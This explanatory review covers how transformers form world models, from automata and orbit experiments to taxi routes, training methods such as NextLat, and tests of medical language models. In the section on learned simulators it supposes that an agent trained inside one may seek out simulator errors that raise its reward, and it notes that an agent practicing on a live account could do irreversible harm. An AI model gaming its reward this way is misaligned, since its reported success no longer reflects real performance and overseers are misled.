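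For many automata, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the sequence. Two layers are enough to track a frog on any number of pads. This is nearly the lattice world where the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had a weak inductive bias, so lack of capacity can't explain that result. The proof is less informative about Manhattan, because the general construction needs a width that grows with the square of the number of states. For 4,580 intersections, that is about 21 million neurons in a layer, though a street grid may well allow something smaller.

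Liu, Ash and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. They used random sequences of 100 tokens and gave the true state after every token. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were erratic, and some got worse as training went on.

Showing a model the true state is the most direct help a designer can give, but it requires knowing that state throughout the training data. Transformers that were shown only some of the states for one of the harder automata could fail to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a recurrent network, still succeeded.

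Even complete labels don't guarantee that a network learns the intended rule. In one task, the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Nearly all random sequences of 100 bits contain between 35 and 65 ones. The transformers' accuracy fell on sequences with unusually few or many ones. They had apparently learned to count the ones and then look up whether the count was odd, which fails for counts that were rare in training. The LSTM made no such errors.

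The transformers also stopped making these errors when the researchers had them write down the state after each token and favor recent tokens when looking back. They then only had to apply a one-step rule, and they stayed accurate on longer sequences. But they lost the transformer's speed, since a hundred moves now took a hundred sequential steps.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to repair the orbit experiment by making three changes to the transformer, each meant to fix a problem that remained after the previous one. (Its first author, Ziming Liu, is not the Liu of the automata study.)

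Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network represents a token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts out random. At first, the embeddings of two neighboring bins are no more similar than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the trained model's embeddings and found that the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. When they used this readout to plot a circular orbit, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

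The paper calls this poor map a deal breaker, because calculating a gravitational force requires an accurate distance. That seems too strong, since the same model predicted positions almost perfectly and Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly accurately from its activations. The later layers must therefore correct much of the map.

Fewer bins do make the map easier to learn. In a simpler experiment with points on sine waves, the error of the map followed

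1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Longer embeddings stopped helping once they had about eight numbers.

The network can also take the coordinates themselves instead of bins, which makes the map part of the input. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it predicted worse than bins. When such a model generates an orbit, each prediction becomes an input to the next, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learns to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size tested. Without noise, they could do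 worse than bins when the dataset was large, which may explain the earlier finding.

These two changes improved the network's predictions, but it still did not learn Newton's mechanics. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained representation probes to read two groups of quantities from the network, one describing the force on the planet and the other describing the shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit. The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to 2.

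| Positions in context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network seems to predict as Kepler did when given a long context and to calculate the force when given a short one. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

A standard approximation shows why two positions push the network toward Newton. If r(t) is the planet's position, a(t) its acceleration and Δt a short interval, then

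r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² · a(t).

The first two terms are simple multiples of the two positions the network receives, so it only has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The short context therefore leaves the network little to work out except the force, which makes the result less surprising than it looks.

The recipe also wouldn't work unchanged on the original data. All the stars in the new experiment have the same mass, but in the 2025 experiment their masses varied. A planet that passes through the same two positions can go to a different place next depending on the star's mass, so the network would need at least a third position to infer the strength of the star's gravity.

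Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained linear probes throughout the network and reported the best result for each quantity. They did not run the inductive bias probe, and they did not edit the activations to check whether the network uses the force. So the force is easy to read from the short-context network, but we don't know whether the network would generalize by the Newtonian state when given a few examples of a new task. They speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they don't test this.

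On the task the paper measured, predicting orbits, the Newtonian model was less accurate than networks with longer contexts. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse's greater robustness to noise. A designer who chose the context length by prediction error would therefore have ended up with a Keplerian model. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation gives the next position from only the current one and the one before it. In an unfamiliar field, a designer could still guess that the laws are local, but would need other evidence that the guess was right.

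### Building in the laws of motion

Several years earlier, a network with much more physics built in had recovered the law of gravitation from real observations. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of data and tested it on the next three.

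Their model is a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. It calculates accelerations as follows:

1. A small neural network takes two bodies and the displacement between them, and outputs a force.
2. The second body gets the same force in the opposite direction, as Newton's third law requires.
3. The model adds up all the forces on each body.
4. It divides the total by a number that belongs to that body, as in Newton's second law, F = ma.

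Training adjusts the force network and the number assigned to each body until the predicted accelerations match the recorded ones. Because the design gives each part a physical role, the researchers knew that the numbers stood for masses and knew to look for the force law in the force network. They ran symbolic regression on 500 of that network's outputs, and the best formula had the same form as Newton's law of gravitation, unlike the formulas from the 2025 transformer.

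The fitted masses had an average error of about 9%. When the researchers replaced the force network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any other, such as low-mass moons. As with the planet's mass in the 2025 orbit experiment, the data contain hardly any information about those masses, and changing the network can't supply the missing information.

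In this case the better world model made better predictions. The neural network's orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, while the formula with refitted masses was as accurate over the three test years as Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula should also apply to other systems, though the paper tests only this one.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method depended on prior knowledge. Besides the two laws of motion, they supplied suitable coordinates, rotated the data at random so that the model would treat all directions alike, and made the formula search favor simple expressions. They didn't need to know the law of gravitation or the masses. The method suits a science in which the general framework is settled and one law is missing, but there is no obvious equivalent of F = ma for a language model.

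### Training for more than the next token

A designer who knows nothing about the domain can still change what the network has to predict. Teoh and colleagues observe that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to keep a summary of the current state. Their method, NextLat, adds a small helper network during training that predicts the transformer's next hidden state (the numbers in its last layer) from its current hidden state and the next token. The function δ plays the same role in a DFA.

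If both networks predict perfectly, each hidden state must contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Intuitively, this is because one can get the next token's probabilities from the hidden state, get the following hidden state from the helper, and repeat to the end of the sequence without looking at the past. The formal proof works backward from the end, where only one token is left to predict.

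That guarantee covers only half of what the agenda requires. A hidden state that stored the entire history would also satisfy it, and the model could still treat two routes to the same corner differently. Any pressure to represent both routes the same way has to come from the helper's small size and the hidden state's limited capacity, which the theorem doesn't address.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random-walk taxi data, along with two methods that predict several future tokens. Multi-token prediction predicts each token from the current hidden state alone. The joint version also uses the tokens between the current position and the one being predicted.

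| Model | Valid routes | Compression precision | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, Vafa and colleagues | 99% | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next-token, retrained | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The first two rows differ in more than the length of training. The retrained model has 48 layers, which helped a lot even though it has far fewer weights than the original. Teoh and colleagues also tested trips of at most 50 moves, compared with up to 100 in the original study, to measure the model's map rather than its ability to plan far ahead. Beckmann and colleagues found that compression scores fall sharply on long trips, so shorter trips alone should raise the score. NextLat should therefore be compared with the retrained model, and its gain in compression over that model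 is modest, from 0.65 to 0.71.

The gain on detours is larger, but the compression score doesn't explain it. Multi-token prediction handled detours as well as NextLat did without improving compression at all. The joint version had half the compression score of the retrained model and still did slightly better on detours. The paper gives no distinction scores and no margins of error for these results, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a training method by its compression score alone.

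Predicting several tokens can also teach a network false connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* shows this with two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. A small linear model trained to predict one step ahead learns only the moves it has seen. When it must also predict E two steps ahead from A, training strengthens the moves from A to both C and D, because both lead to E, even though the move from A to D never occurred. The same training pressure that merges histories with a common future can also merge states that should stay distinct.

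The paper's remedy trains the model to make its prediction for each future step match the hidden state it actually reaches there. These "ground-truth" hidden states, as the paper calls them, come from the model itself, so the designer doesn't need to know the true ones. On small artificial street networks, the similarity between hidden states for routes with the same goal and next position was 0.22 under next-token training, 0.32 when the model predicted four tokens, and 0.38 with the remedy. The paper also reports better robustness to disturbances on the Manhattan data.

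Teoh and colleagues also used NextLat and the two multi-token methods to train language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text. The better of two versions of NextLat raised average accuracy on eight standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting the next word. The multi-token methods barely changed average accuracy. NextLat added little overhead, and the helper could draft several words ahead for the main model to check, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster. Teoh and colleagues didn't test whether any of these language models had a better world model, and the models are small by current standards.

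NextLat helped more on some puzzles. In one, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. NextLat raised accuracy from 33.1% to as much as 58.7%, though multi-token prediction reached 57.3%. Each model was trained on only one puzzle, so the results don't show that a single model would transfer better to new tasks. The inductive bias probe could test that.

Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track repeated rearrangements of five objects, using sequences of 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the helper network, running on its own from the transformer's first hidden state, got more than 95% right on sequences of 36 steps. As in the experiments with LSTMs, a network that had to update one state at a time learned a rule that kept working on longer sequences.

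### Wider training data

The random-walk data produced a far better taxi model than realistic routes did, which suggests training on more varied behavior, but such data can be hard to collect. Vafa and colleagues generated their walks from the street map. Someone without the map could send out drivers to try random turns, but that would be slow and expensive. Exploration can be even harder in other fields. Yang (2026) points out in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that a single action can take days when an agent trains machine-learning models, that checking a scientific result can take months, and that an agent practicing on someone's live computer account could do irreversible harm. Text has no obvious counterpart to random legal moves, because random sentences don't describe possible situations.

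Random data can also be narrower than they seem. The bits in the odd-or-even task were as random as possible, but they gave the network almost no examples of the unusual counts it needed. The examples a network needs depend partly on which quantities it ends up calculating, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

Some methods make the training data more varied without new observations. Lemos and colleagues randomly rotated their solar system data to produce many versions of it, which required knowing that gravity works the same way in every direction. Adding noise to past positions requires even less knowledge, and it made generated orbits more accurate in the orbit experiments. Neither method adds situations that are missing from the data altogether, such as the endgames that champions never reach.

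### Leaving the state to a simulator

A language model asked for directions could also pass the two addresses to routing software. The software stores the streets explicitly and gives the same route from a corner regardless of how the taxi got there. If its map is right, it passes the compression and distinction tests, and when a street closes, someone can delete it without retraining anything. The language model still has to recognize when to call the software and translate the request correctly, so it can misunderstand the user even if the map is perfect.

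This works where someone has already written a good simulator. Yang argues that hand-written simulators are often too unrealistic, because their images and physics differ from what a robot encounters and simulated scientific processes can diverge from experiments. Yang proposes learning the simulator from records of real interactions instead. An agent would practice mostly inside the learned simulator and act only occasionally in the real world, and the results would improve both the agent and the simulator.

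A designer can build a learned simulator without knowing how the world works, but this brings back the problem the simulator was meant to solve. The simulator may predict the recorded interactions well and still be wrong about actions that rarely appear in them. An agent trained for reward inside it may even learn to seek out errors that increase its reward. The simulator would therefore need the same kind of testing as the taxi model.

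Lemos and colleagues' formula suggests a compromise in which researchers train a network on the data and then extract a short program that people can read and check. A language model might also write the simulator and test it against observations. Some models in *Beyond Memorization* did part of this by constructing automata, but they worked from a description rather than from data. No published study appears to have compared such a system with an implicit world model on the agenda's tests. Writing such a program also requires deciding what its state contains, which is straightforward when modeling a taxi but not when modeling a patient.

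## Testing where nobody knows the true states, with medicine as the case

To test a taxi model for compression, researchers use the street map to find pairs of routes that end at the same corner. A hospital testing whether a language model tracks a patient's condition has no equivalent map. It has records of what doctors saw and did, but no complete list of the conditions a patient can be in and no exact rules for how one leads to another.

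In most of the uses people care about, nobody knows the true states. Medicine is a good case because companies already market language models to patients, and researchers have tried several ways of testing the models without knowing those states. Each way requires choices that researchers don't have to make when they can check a model against a street map.

### When are two patients in the same state?

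In medicine, the closest equivalent of two routes to the same corner would be two patient histories after which each later course of events has the same probability in both cases, whatever the doctors do next. By that definition, probably no two patients have ever been in the same state, since small differences in age or blood pressure slightly change the odds of some later event.

The tester therefore has to ignore some differences between patients. If the tester groups patients by diagnosis alone, two people with pneumonia count as being in the same state, even if one has failing kidneys and needs a lower dose of some antibiotics. A model that correctly recommends different doses for them fails the compression test. If the tester instead includes every laboratory value, no two records share a state, so there are no pairs to compare.

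Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a medical world model. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition, which requires a learned and tested model of how a state changes over time. They note that researchers use the term for systems ranging from patient simulators to programs that guide an ultrasound probe, and that these systems differ in what counts as a state or an action and in how far ahead they predict.

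One solution is to let doctors' decisions define the states. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether models give the same advice when someone describes a case differently. The advice concerns whether patients can look after themselves, should see a clinician, or need a test or referral. A new description might change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated their analysis on only the cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both descriptions.

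On these cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 12.5 points on whether the patient should see a clinician and by 19.5 points on tests and referrals. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.3 and 15.6 points, respectively.

The physicians' judgments were stable partly because the researchers kept only cases where the majority hadn't changed its mind. The models' losses are still good evidence that these two models treat equivalent descriptions differently. However, both models are fairly small, and such broad advice defines the states very coarsely, since two patients who should both see a clinician may have nothing else in common.

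### Changing one fact in the record

The opposite test changes a fact that should affect the advice. Turk (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, using the records of 224 cancer patients whose cases had gone to a tumor board, a meeting of specialists who decide on treatment. A program edited one fact in a record, and six models recommended treatments for the original and the edited version.

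Turk wrote down in advance how each edit should change the advice. For example, if a breast tumor changes from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending drugs that target HER2. Another language model gave 1 point for the right change, 0.5 for mentioning the new fact without acting on it, and 0 for no change. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.309 for GPT-5.4 to 0.473 for Grok 4.20. The table shows the lowest and highest average for each main type of edit.

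| Edit to the record | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a tumor marker such as HER2 | 0.326 | 0.523 |
| Add an earlier treatment that failed | 0.582 | 0.868 |
| Delete mentions of tumor markers | 0.225 | 0.406 |
| Add or remove a past operation | 0.039 | 0.172 |

The low score in the last row may partly reflect how the records were edited, and not only how little the models' advice depends on whether a surgeon has already removed the tumor. The editing program matched patterns in the text, so it could delete the entry for an operation but leave later notes that described the patient as "post-op." A sensible doctor would conclude that an entry was missing, not that the operation never happened. A model that did the same and left its advice unchanged would score 0.

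Three medical professionals checked a sample of the results. At least one of them flagged 29 of the 49 that involved surgery as medically incoherent, for instance because the program had added an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. Turk reports that the models still failed on the coherent cases, but only 20 remained, with at most five for any model. One rule also requires the model to explain that the operation is "no longer documented," but a model given only the edited record has no evidence that it ever was.

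The surgery scores are therefore poor evidence of a faulty world model. Some of the failure also seems to come from difficulty finding the relevant fact in a long record (the typical one has about 80,000 characters). When the models could request one section of the record at a time, five of the six did better on a set of 100 surgery edits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.070 to 0.273. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 0.050 although it read much the same sections, so its problem may be different.

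Turk claims more broadly that a model can match the specialists' recommendations well and still react poorly to changes. Among the six models, those that rank higher on one measure do tend to rank lower on the other, but with so few models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with questions about drug safety. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% on fixed cases to 45.1% on cases with changed patient facts, and every model did worse on the changed cases. Some of the changed cases came in linked pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on changed cases, got both cases right in 48.3% of pairs. A model that was right on 70% of individual cases and made its mistakes at random would get both right in about the same share of pairs.

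The models' performance also differed between changes that activate a safety rule and changes that deactivate one, even when the models recognized the new fact. This is better evidence that they have trouble applying the rules, because a model that had merely overlooked the change wouldn't have recognized it.

A third study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), has the models edit the cases themselves. Each model makes the smallest realistic change that should alter its answer, then answers the new question. MedGemma 27B succeeded when it changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms and its answer for the starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini changed a 24-year-old patient from a man to a woman but kept the same answer.

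GPT-4o mini's answer may well have been correct for both patients. It failed to follow the instructions because it chose a change that didn't matter, which is little evidence about its medical knowledge of the disease. The study also separates unchanged answers from format failures, which are replies that a program couldn't read. If it had combined them, a model that gave the right medical answer in the wrong format would have appeared not to react to the patient.

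### Chance and hidden facts

A taxi either can or can't turn north at a given corner. Almost anything can happen to a patient, so two states usually differ in how probable each outcome is, and a list of possible outcomes would hardly distinguish them. Doctors also can't observe the state directly. The standard mathematical description of such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has five parts:

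- S, the hidden states;
- A, the actions, such as treatments;
- O, the observations, such as test results;
- T, a function that gives the probability of each next state after a state and an action;
- Ω, a function that gives the probability of each observation after a state and an action.

In a POMDP, even a perfect observer knows only how probable each hidden state is, given the observations so far. These probabilities are called a belief state, and predictions depend on them as they depended on the intersection in the taxi example.

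Suppose 10% of people with certain symptoms have a disease. A test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 8, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of about 47%. If a second test with the same error rates then comes back negative, that result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, to 16:81, or about 16%. The answer is the same if the negative result comes first, provided that the errors of the two tests are unrelated and the disease hasn't changed in the meantime.

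A tester could therefore swap the order of two such results and check that the model's estimate stays the same. This compression test doesn't require anyone to know who has the disease. But the tester shouldn't require the same prediction for every patient who has it, because one may have tested positive and another negative, and the model's predictions should be based only on what can be inferred from the record.

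Chance also limits how well a correct model can score. If a patient has a 70% chance of recovering within a week, the best yes-or-no forecast is "yes," and it is wrong 30% of the time. Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026), in *Future Querying*, accept this limit and test whether language models can act as implicit medical world models by asking them about patients' futures. They build each question as follows:

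1. A language model picks a report from a patient's records and writes a question and answer about something in it.
2. A program picks a random earlier moment to serve as the present.
3. The model under test reads only the reports from before that moment, then answers the question about the later date.
4. Another language model judges whether the answer agrees with the real one.

They made 164,911 questions from the hospital notes of 9,733 intensive-care patients and another 53,612 from the records of invented patients. On the real notes, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 got more than half of the test questions right, both by a narrow margin. Three small models reached 43% to 46% after fine-tuning on such questions, 12 to 22 points higher than before.

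Willems and colleagues say that answering such questions well is necessary but not sufficient for being a medical world model. They don't expect a model to score 100%, and they use the scores only to compare models. Without knowing how predictable the patients were, nobody can tell whether 50% is a poor score or close to the best possible. Willems and colleagues list a comparison with clinicians among the next steps.

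Some of the score may also come from information other than the patient's history. The questions are about things that appear in a later report, so a question about a complication may hint that the doctors had reason to consider it. A model could also answer from what usually happens in intensive care. The paper gives no results for a model given the questions without the patient's history, which would show how much the history contributed.

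Errors aren't necessarily signs of a bad world model either. A refusal counts as wrong, even if the model declines because the outcome is uncertain. MedGemma, a small model trained for medicine, scored lowest of the three before fine-tuning and gained the most from it. It may have learned how patients' conditions develop, or what sort of answer the questions called for.

Willems and colleagues leave consistency checks to future work, but some would be simple. A model shouldn't assign a higher probability to a patient going home within three days than within seven. As with the order of test results, one can check this without knowing what happened to the patient.

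### Which tasks must a correct model handle?

Even when everyone agrees on the facts of a case, a model's score depends on what the tester wants it to do with them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received the patient's symptoms first, and examination findings and laboratory results later. The questions covered the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

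In *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, its announcement of the study, the hospital group Mass General Brigham reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed at the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper concludes that language models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

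Under the strict rule behind the failure rate, a model fails a question unless its answer includes every correct option in the manual's key and no incorrect one. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports only that the failure rates for final diagnosis under this rule were below 40%, so the hospital's 90% figure probably comes from a more lenient count.

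With partial credit, the gap between differential and final diagnosis is much smaller. Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*, a physician's commentary, puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%. If a question had six options and a model judged each one correctly 75% of the time, with its errors at random, it would get all six right 18% of the time, a failure rate of 82%. In Rao and colleagues' own statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

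The strict rule also can't show that the models settled on one answer too early, because a model that lists only one disease fails it, but a model that lists two too many also fails it. To support that conclusion, the researchers would need to report how many correct options the models left out and how many incorrect ones they added.

Medical students matched the models' free-text answers to the manual's options, but it is unclear from the paper whether the models saw those options. If they didn't, they had to guess how unlikely a disease must be before it drops off the list. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings switched off and didn't compare the models with clinicians. The models' lists seldom matched the key exactly, which could be because the models misjudged the patient's condition or because they applied a different standard for how long the list should be.

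Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used a more generous rule. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and checked whether its list of possible diagnoses included the right one. The same answers can score very differently depending on what counts as correct. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and came first in 52%. epocrates, a medical information service, reports from the published version that the 78.3% rises to 97.9% if near misses count.

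They also compared the later model o1 with two experienced physicians on 79 real emergency patients. The table shows how often each one's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency room | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After seeing the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

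The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and information was scarcest, the stage at which Rao and colleagues found models weakest. With 79 patients, each percentage is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so the exact size of the lead means little. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

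The two studies are compatible because they score answers differently. A long list is more likely to contain the right disease but less likely to match an answer key exactly. A doctor worried about missing something dangerous might prefer the long list, while one deciding which tests to order might prefer the short one. Anyone who applied the inductive bias probe to medicine would face the same choice when picking tasks. Physics is a guide to which tasks to try for a planet, but for a patient the choice depends on what the hospital intends to do.

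### From 29 cases to every patient

The remaining difficulty is statistical, because medical researchers are limited to the cases they can get, while the researchers in the taxi experiments could generate as many new trips as they wanted. According to the abstract of Vafa's talk at Stanford University, judging what a model has understood requires combining computational techniques with classical statistical ideas.

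Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses by putting 258 questions to each of 21 models three times, but the questions come from only 29 cases. More repetitions would measure a model's performance on those cases more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it does on other patients. Even if a model handled all 29 cases perfectly and the cases were a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Teaching cases aren't a random sample, though, since their authors choose them to be instructive.

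Checking a model's probabilities takes even more data. To tell a state with a 10% risk of a complication from one with a 15% risk, a hospital would need about 700 patients in each state, by the usual standards for planning such a study. This limits how finely the tester can divide patients into states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a million possible states, so most of them would contain nobody from Willems and colleagues' hospital notes, which cover fewer than 10,000 patients.

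Consistency tests need fewer patients. If a tester draws 300 random pairs of equivalent records and the model never contradicts itself, the tester can be 95% confident that it contradicts itself on fewer than 1% of such pairs, however many possible states there are. This holds only for pairs drawn in the same way, so the tester needs a new sample if the hospital begins to admit different patients or changes its treatments.

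### Explore first, then change the world

A different kind of test deliberately changes the world and doesn't depend on what states the learner uses internally. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call their protocol WorldTest. The learner first explores a world freely, with no goal or reward, and can restart it whenever it likes. It knows what type of task will follow but not the details. When it decides that it is ready, the tester creates a modified world:

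τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M is the original world and ξ stands for the randomly chosen details of the task. The function τ maps M and ξ to a modified world M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The score depends only on what the learner does in M′, so a person, a language model and a planning program can all take the same test.

AutumnBench is Warrier and colleagues' first set of such tests. It consists of 43 small grid worlds, which include simple games and simulations of growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. There are three tasks for each world, 129 in all:

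- *Masked-frame prediction*: watch a sequence with parts hidden, then choose what the hidden part of the last frame looks like from six options.
- *Change detection*: notice when one of the world's rules changes. The learner gets partial credit for noticing late and none for raising the alarm too early.
- *Planning*: bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three types of task.

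People and models also explored differently. Restarts and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as one would to check whether the same action has the same effect. The models repeated much less. When a world changed during the test, models sometimes detected contradictions between their observations and the rules they had learned, but kept using those rules.

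However, the comparison favors people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, because Warrier and colleagues wanted to represent someone who was making an effort. On a task scored only as right or wrong, this gives full marks if at least five of the 20 succeed. If all 20 guessed among six options, that would happen on about 23% of problems, while a single guesser would be right on 17%. Each model had only one attempt. People may well have been better anyway, but measuring by how much would require comparing a typical person's attempt with a typical model's.

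The models in the study also date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models have become much better at learning by exploring, so the gap on AutumnBench may have shrunk.

A low score on AutumnBench doesn't show whether the learner explored badly, drew the wrong conclusions from what it saw, or understood the world but planned poorly. Giving every learner the same record of someone else's exploration would remove the first possibility. Warrier and colleagues say they would need experiments like this to find out whether people do better because they restart. A learner with a high score on these three types of task could still fail on a fourth.

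WorldTest still needs a world that the tester controls, even though it doesn't require agreement on the states inside the learner. Warrier and colleagues wrote all 43 worlds as programs, so they knew the right answers and could change any rule. In medicine, nobody can return a patient to an earlier state or try treatments at random to see what happens.

A simulated patient would allow both, but someone would still have to check the simulator against real patients. Willems and colleagues' invented records need the same check because a language model wrote them.

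Testing a model on a new population is a more realistic way to change the conditions it faces. Fan and colleagues describe Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 people in Britain, then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it. Such a test can show whether predictions hold in another country, but not what would happen if doctors treated people differently, because the records in both countries reflect the treatments doctors chose.

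Randomized trials do provide that information, because chance decides who gets which treatment. A tester could give a model the details of a trial that finished after the model was trained and ask it to predict the difference between the groups. Even then, the trial shows only average differences, because no one observes how the same patient would have done on both treatments. Fan and colleagues therefore ask for stronger evidence when a model compares treatments than when it only forecasts. A hospital can use its own records to check whether a model predicts how many beds it will need, but it should want evidence from trials before using the same model to help choose a treatment.
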